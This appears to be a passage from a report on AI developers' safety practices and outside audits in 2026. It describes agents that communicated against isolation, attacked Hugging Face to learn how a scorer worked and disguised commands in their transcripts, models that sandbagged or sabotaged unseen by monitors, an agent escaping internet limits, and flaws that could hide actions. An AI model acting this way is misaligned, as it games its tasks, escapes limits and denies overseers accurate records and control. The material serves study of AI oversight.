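OpenAI has also reached conclusions that cost it money. In early August 2026, it said it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest level for hacking ability in its safety framework. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1, the first time the company had given it to a model.

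The rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards and delay parts of its work. The company also limited access to the model's strongest hacking abilities. It acknowledged that this would block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A firm that always skewed its assessments to sell its models as quickly as possible would probably have rated Astra lower. However, a "Critical" rating also shows customers that a model is extraordinarily capable, so it was not entirely bad for OpenAI.

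OpenAI then judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release, and it released Astra on September 3. The decision to sell the model depended on OpenAI's own assessment of how well those safeguards worked. That is harder to establish than whether a model can break into a browser.

Some of the evidence is impressive. In tests designed to tempt a model into attacking nearby systems instead of doing its task, GPT-5.6 Sol with its product safeguards off attempted an attack in 56 per cent of cases, while Astra never did. In tests that try to trick a model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

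As with Fisher-Price's home trial, a clean result can't rule out a rare fault. A model that misbehaved in 1 per cent of such situations would have about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a hundred of them without misbehaving. OpenAI also based the temptation tests on the Hugging Face incident. A model that has learned not to repeat one kind of attack may behave worse in a situation nobody has thought to test.

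OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a result that weakens the company's own case. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade the monitors. But monitoring is one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on to release Astra.

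Delays are better evidence of a company's priorities than statements, because the company gives something up by delaying. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. It says meeting its new security standards caused great cost and delay, though it has not published a figure. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills.

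In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Press Trust of India reported that it did so because an agent had got past internet restrictions during a training run on September 20. Soon afterwards, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. If that account is right, a company's own tests can stop a valuable product before anyone outside has complained. Fisher-Price, by contrast, sold the Rock 'n Play despite its Safety Committee's doubts.

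OpenAI's training pauses followed incidents, whereas the delay to Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra followed tests. Decisions based on tests are more encouraging because they don't depend on someone getting hurt first. In both cases, though, OpenAI decides when it is safe to resume. Outsiders can't tell whether two weeks was long enough, or which models a developer should have held back but didn't.

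The companies have also corrected smaller mistakes in public. On September 22, nearly three weeks after the launch, OpenAI (2026) revised Astra's results on a health test because it had set up the test wrongly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported that Opus 5.5, without the extra safeguards in the commercial product, refused malicious requests less often than the other models it was compared with. In its launch announcement, Anthropic gave more prominence to the model's record score on an alignment test.

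### Grades from an outside panel

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine AI companies on 37 indicators of safety practice. The latest edition of this assessment, published in July 2026, covers evidence up to June 3, before the Hugging Face attack. The table shows the companies' overall grades and their grades in three of the six subjects.

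| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

The three leading companies did best at sharing information. No company earned more than a D+ for its plans to prevent a catastrophe caused by very powerful AI. The panel found that the safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. It recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's internal safety advisers.

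The reviewers judged the companies against their own absolute standards, and several have long argued publicly for stricter control of AI. A reviewer less worried about catastrophe might give higher grades for the same evidence. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades, because a harsh reviewer grades every company harshly.

The index measures practices rather than harm. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of its three best-rated companies, disclosed serious incidents within weeks of its publication, while several companies with failing grades made no comparable disclosures. These disclosures don't make the ranking wrong, because Anthropic and OpenAI run some of the most capable models and publish more about what goes wrong.

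Much of the panel's evidence also came from the companies. The panel used their published documents, other public material and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. A reviewer could see that a developer had written a procedure for testing its models, but not whether its staff followed it shortly before a launch.

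## Outside evaluation and audit of AI developers

To find out whether a developer's staff follow its safety procedures, an outsider has to examine the company as well as its models. Until the autumn of 2026, most outside evaluators had tested only models.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

A model test measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave. A company audit also covers who monitors the model, how staff respond to warnings and who can stop a release. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a company's overall risk from a test of one component, since a model can cause harm inside the company even if nobody outside uses it.

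Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model can miss serious risks. The company may have used the model internally long before outsiders see it. Many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company monitors every use. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo, a research lab that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI, hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in showing that ordinary tests fall short.

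METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June to estimate the longest task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model could complete in half of its attempts. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when it excluded cheating. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

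OpenAI had also told METR about misbehaviour it had caught in its own use of the model. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too, but added that checking whether models were learning to evade the monitoring would require deep access to OpenAI's systems. About two weeks later, OpenAI failed to notice when agents from an experiment that included Sol attacked Hugging Face.

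METR had seen Sol hide code in its submissions to discover a task's secret tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also trying to learn how an automated scorer worked, so METR's test of the model had detected the relevant behaviour. METR's optimism about OpenAI was based on what the company had shared, and the company's monitoring did not fully cover evaluations, where the attack began.

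METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a wider study, done that spring, of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study also drew on private information about how the companies used these models. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. The July attack came close to this, because although OpenAI had started the agents itself, hundreds of them then worked together without its knowledge. No single developer could have compared all four companies in this way.

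### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack, OpenAI let three outsiders study what its agents had done. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days on site over three visits, and describe what they found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack.

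Many of the agents had a hacking task that was unintentionally impossible, and they set out to trick the scorer into passing them. Within hours they worked out how to forge the data that proved a break-in, but they believed the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained it. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had not implemented such a check. The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

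Some agents also learned to disguise the commands in their own transcripts. The researchers found successful but small-scale disguises in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, so auditors can't assume that such transcripts are accurate.

The researchers understood more by returning to OpenAI. At first they thought "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, was a stage of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, which usually referred to the agent that had organised much of the work. OpenAI did not supply a fuller set of transcripts until that visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps.

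OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and left out earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of its own systems, and its planned fixes. OpenAI's own report drew partly on the outsiders' work, but they did not see it before publication or check its claims. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker confirmation than it might seem. California's attorney general alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

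The researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because the transcripts were so long. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the researchers also described the agents as often unreliable in their own report.

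According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a more thorough investigation of such an incident would require researchers to run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also remove parts of the training data to see how this changed the behaviour.

METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring between July 21 and August 11, with one researcher each. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape security limits and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

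### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion in May but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had surveyed too few employees, framed the questions poorly and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

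METR agreed with Anthropic's verdict because of evidence that appeared later, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. A reader who checked only whether the verdict was right would have missed the weakness of Anthropic's method, which could produce a wrong verdict on a more capable model.

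Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, so readers can see what changed. In the updated review, METR noted that Anthropic relied heavily on evidence it had not published. METR did not judge whether Anthropic had been right to leave that evidence out.

The disagreement was sharper over Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, to meet the threshold, progress must be going, or look set to go, twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research,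 and AI must be a plausible cause.

METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

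Given that interval, the true figure could be above or below two. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a filing for its share offering that week, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company had not denied the trend, and according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in September.

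Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR may therefore have told Anthropic's leaders little they did not already suspect. The public learned more, because METR found that the published August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

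The investigation also shows why an auditor should not rely on staff surveys. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but the models' capabilities were improving only about twice as fast as before. These figures measure different things, but an auditor with only the survey answers could have badly misjudged the pace of progress.

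### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays them

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

Anthropic chose Accenture as its evaluator and pays it directly. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund. An open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum rules out significant other business between an evaluator and the developer it examines. Accenture advises companies on using AI and already had a commercial partnership with Anthropic, so the arrangement appears not to meet that standard.

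The Arthur Andersen partners who depended on the Enron account protected it, even though the firm could have survived losing Enron. Accenture has many other clients and could also survive losing Anthropic. It would help to know whether the Accenture managers who oversee the evaluation are also responsible for sales that depend on Anthropic.

METR accepts no payment from AI companies or their executives and relies on donations. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest but leaves open whether friendships, shared beliefs or the prospect of future jobs affect METR's judgement.

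METR also depends on developers for access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of models, and developers cooperated in 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. An evaluator that angers a developer may lose access even if the developer isn't paying it. The worked example of a paid auditor would apply here with future access in place of future fees.

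Wijk and colleagues were unusually open about this pressure. They stood by their findings, but wrote that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents had affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments also knew that their role had influenced them, but greatly underestimated how much.

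### How much an embedded evaluator can see

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names the four groups that would begin the assessments.

| Group | What it will examine | Limits on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to and can withhold some information |
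| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

This is still more than most evaluators had a year earlier. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire and that Goodfire declined.

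If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that person. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told NPR that interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

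Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's honest mistake. It also means that a worried employee can help most by pointing Apollo to evidence it can check, but may not do so if they expect OpenAI to learn of the conversation.

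Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that METR will publish the results. The assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating began earlier, under a separate arrangement, so it doesn't show how well the new arrangement works.

### Who decides what the public reads

Dario Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication on October 5. One of the two people said Anthropic's position had shifted by October 8.

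Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it sought only the right to redact confidential information, not approval over full reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

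The agreements behind earlier work varied. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on Sol. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

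The review of OpenAI's monitoring produced a 61-page report for the company and a broad summary for the public. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. In the Hugging Face investigation, they could describe the high-level terms of their work and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important.

METR could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted parts of METR's report on the pace of research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A table in the report shows which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR acknowledges that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

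McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying. He may be right, but a company with something to hide could make the same argument. In Grossman's model, a buyer treats a missing fact as bad news because an honest seller has no reason to withhold it. Here an honest developer does have a reason, so readers can't infer much from a redaction.

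Another reviewer could read the full evidence and publish only whether it supports METR's conclusions, which would reveal no further secrets. This would help only if someone other than METR or Anthropic chose the reviewer.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A short delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding that a company has misjudged a risk, since customers may be relying on that judgement in the meantime.

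### What happens after a bad finding

None of these evaluators can stop a release or require a developer to fix a problem. OpenAI decided how to fix the flaws in its monitoring, and Anthropic decides whether it has crossed its own threshold. McCandlish promised another report on the pace of research and on where the company stood under its policy.

The White House accord of September 2026 does little to change this. The one-page document lists independent evaluation among four safety measures but does not specify how to conduct it. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump has called it "morally binding".

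OpenAI presented its four assessments as part of its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access. The accord sets no minimum for access or publication, so almost any arrangement with an outside evaluator would comply, and an auditor can't use it as a standard.

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose the most serious risks. They may skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement powers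 following a year later.

Governments have other ways to create demand for audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that public bodies require audits before buying advanced AI, especially for health and defence. They also want governments to settle which AI risks insurers may exclude from coverage. An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to demand a strict examiner, just as the owners of American nuclear plants do.

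### How much assurance an audit gives

The word "audit" can describe a week spent questioning a model or months spent reading a company's internal records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a starting point for all developers of frontier AI, meaning models no more than about a year behind the most advanced. At this level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.

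At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. Auditors would take even less on trust at AAL-3, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

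Suppose a developer claims to monitor every internal use of its models. An auditor at the lowest level could test the monitor and read the developer's description of where it runs. At AAL-2, she could also inspect internal records and interview staff to see whether they describe the same system. To reach AAL-4, she would have to establish that the company was not running a model somewhere it had never shown her.

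By this standard, METR's test of Sol probably belongs near the bottom of the scale. Its study of Anthropic's research went much deeper but covered only one question, and an AAL-2 audit would have to cover the whole company. OpenAI's four assessments are also divided by subject, so none of the four groups will be able to vouch for the whole company, even if they all do excellent work.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues think that an audit's conclusion should lapse when the assumptions behind it stop being true, and that serious incidents and new releases should prompt fresh reviews. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's July models on November 5, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two more internal models.

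### Objections to outside audits

Companies reasonably worry about trade secrets, because an evaluator who learns how one developer trains its models could help a rival. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having staff observe evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. OpenAI already required the researchers who tested its monitoring to use company devices that never left the building. Such controls on copying protect secrets without limiting what an evaluator can learn. Company observers are more worrying, because employees may speak less freely in front of them.

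A ban on working for two developers would also worsen a shortage of experts. METR has examined both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few organisations could replace it. Experienced evaluators miss less, but they have often worked with the company before, as Apollo had with OpenAI on several studies before it joined the new programme. This familiarity may make evaluations less reliable, since factory auditors reported fewer violations when someone on the team had visited before. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors, combining specialists from several groups in one team, and requiring a break before people move between auditing a company and working for it.

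Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against leaving oversight to a few organisations. If METR overlooks a type of risk, every developer that relies on it may be affected. More evaluators would help only if developers can't pick the most lenient one. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want standard terms of engagement and a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB.

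A more basic problem is that nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks. METR's estimates for Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating. A completely independent evaluator with full access would have had the same difficulty.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a narrower task, in which the developer makes specific safety claims and outsiders try to prove them false. In its work at OpenAI, for example, Apollo will test the claim that models have not tried to undermine their developer's controls during internal use. One clear counterexample would refute that claim. If Apollo found none, the claim would remain unproven, but readers would know what Apollo had looked for. However, the developer largely chooses which claims to make, and may overlook the most important risk.

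Weak audits could make people feel safer than they should, as the certificate for the Karachi factory may have done. METR's warning about its Sol report is a good precaution, but a company can mention the evaluation in a launch announcement without repeating the warning. Employees may also search less carefully if they expect an outsider to find what they miss.

Developers generally describe outside evaluation as an addition to their own work. OpenAI says it lets outside teams use their own methods to reach an assessment. Anthropic says its models' safety remains its own responsibility. This division makes sense because staff know the systems best and can test a model every day. A developer that handed all its safety work to outsiders would be slower to notice problems. But outside findings can supplement a developer's judgement without ever overruling it. When METR and Anthropic disagreed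 about the early warning threshold, Anthropic had the final say.
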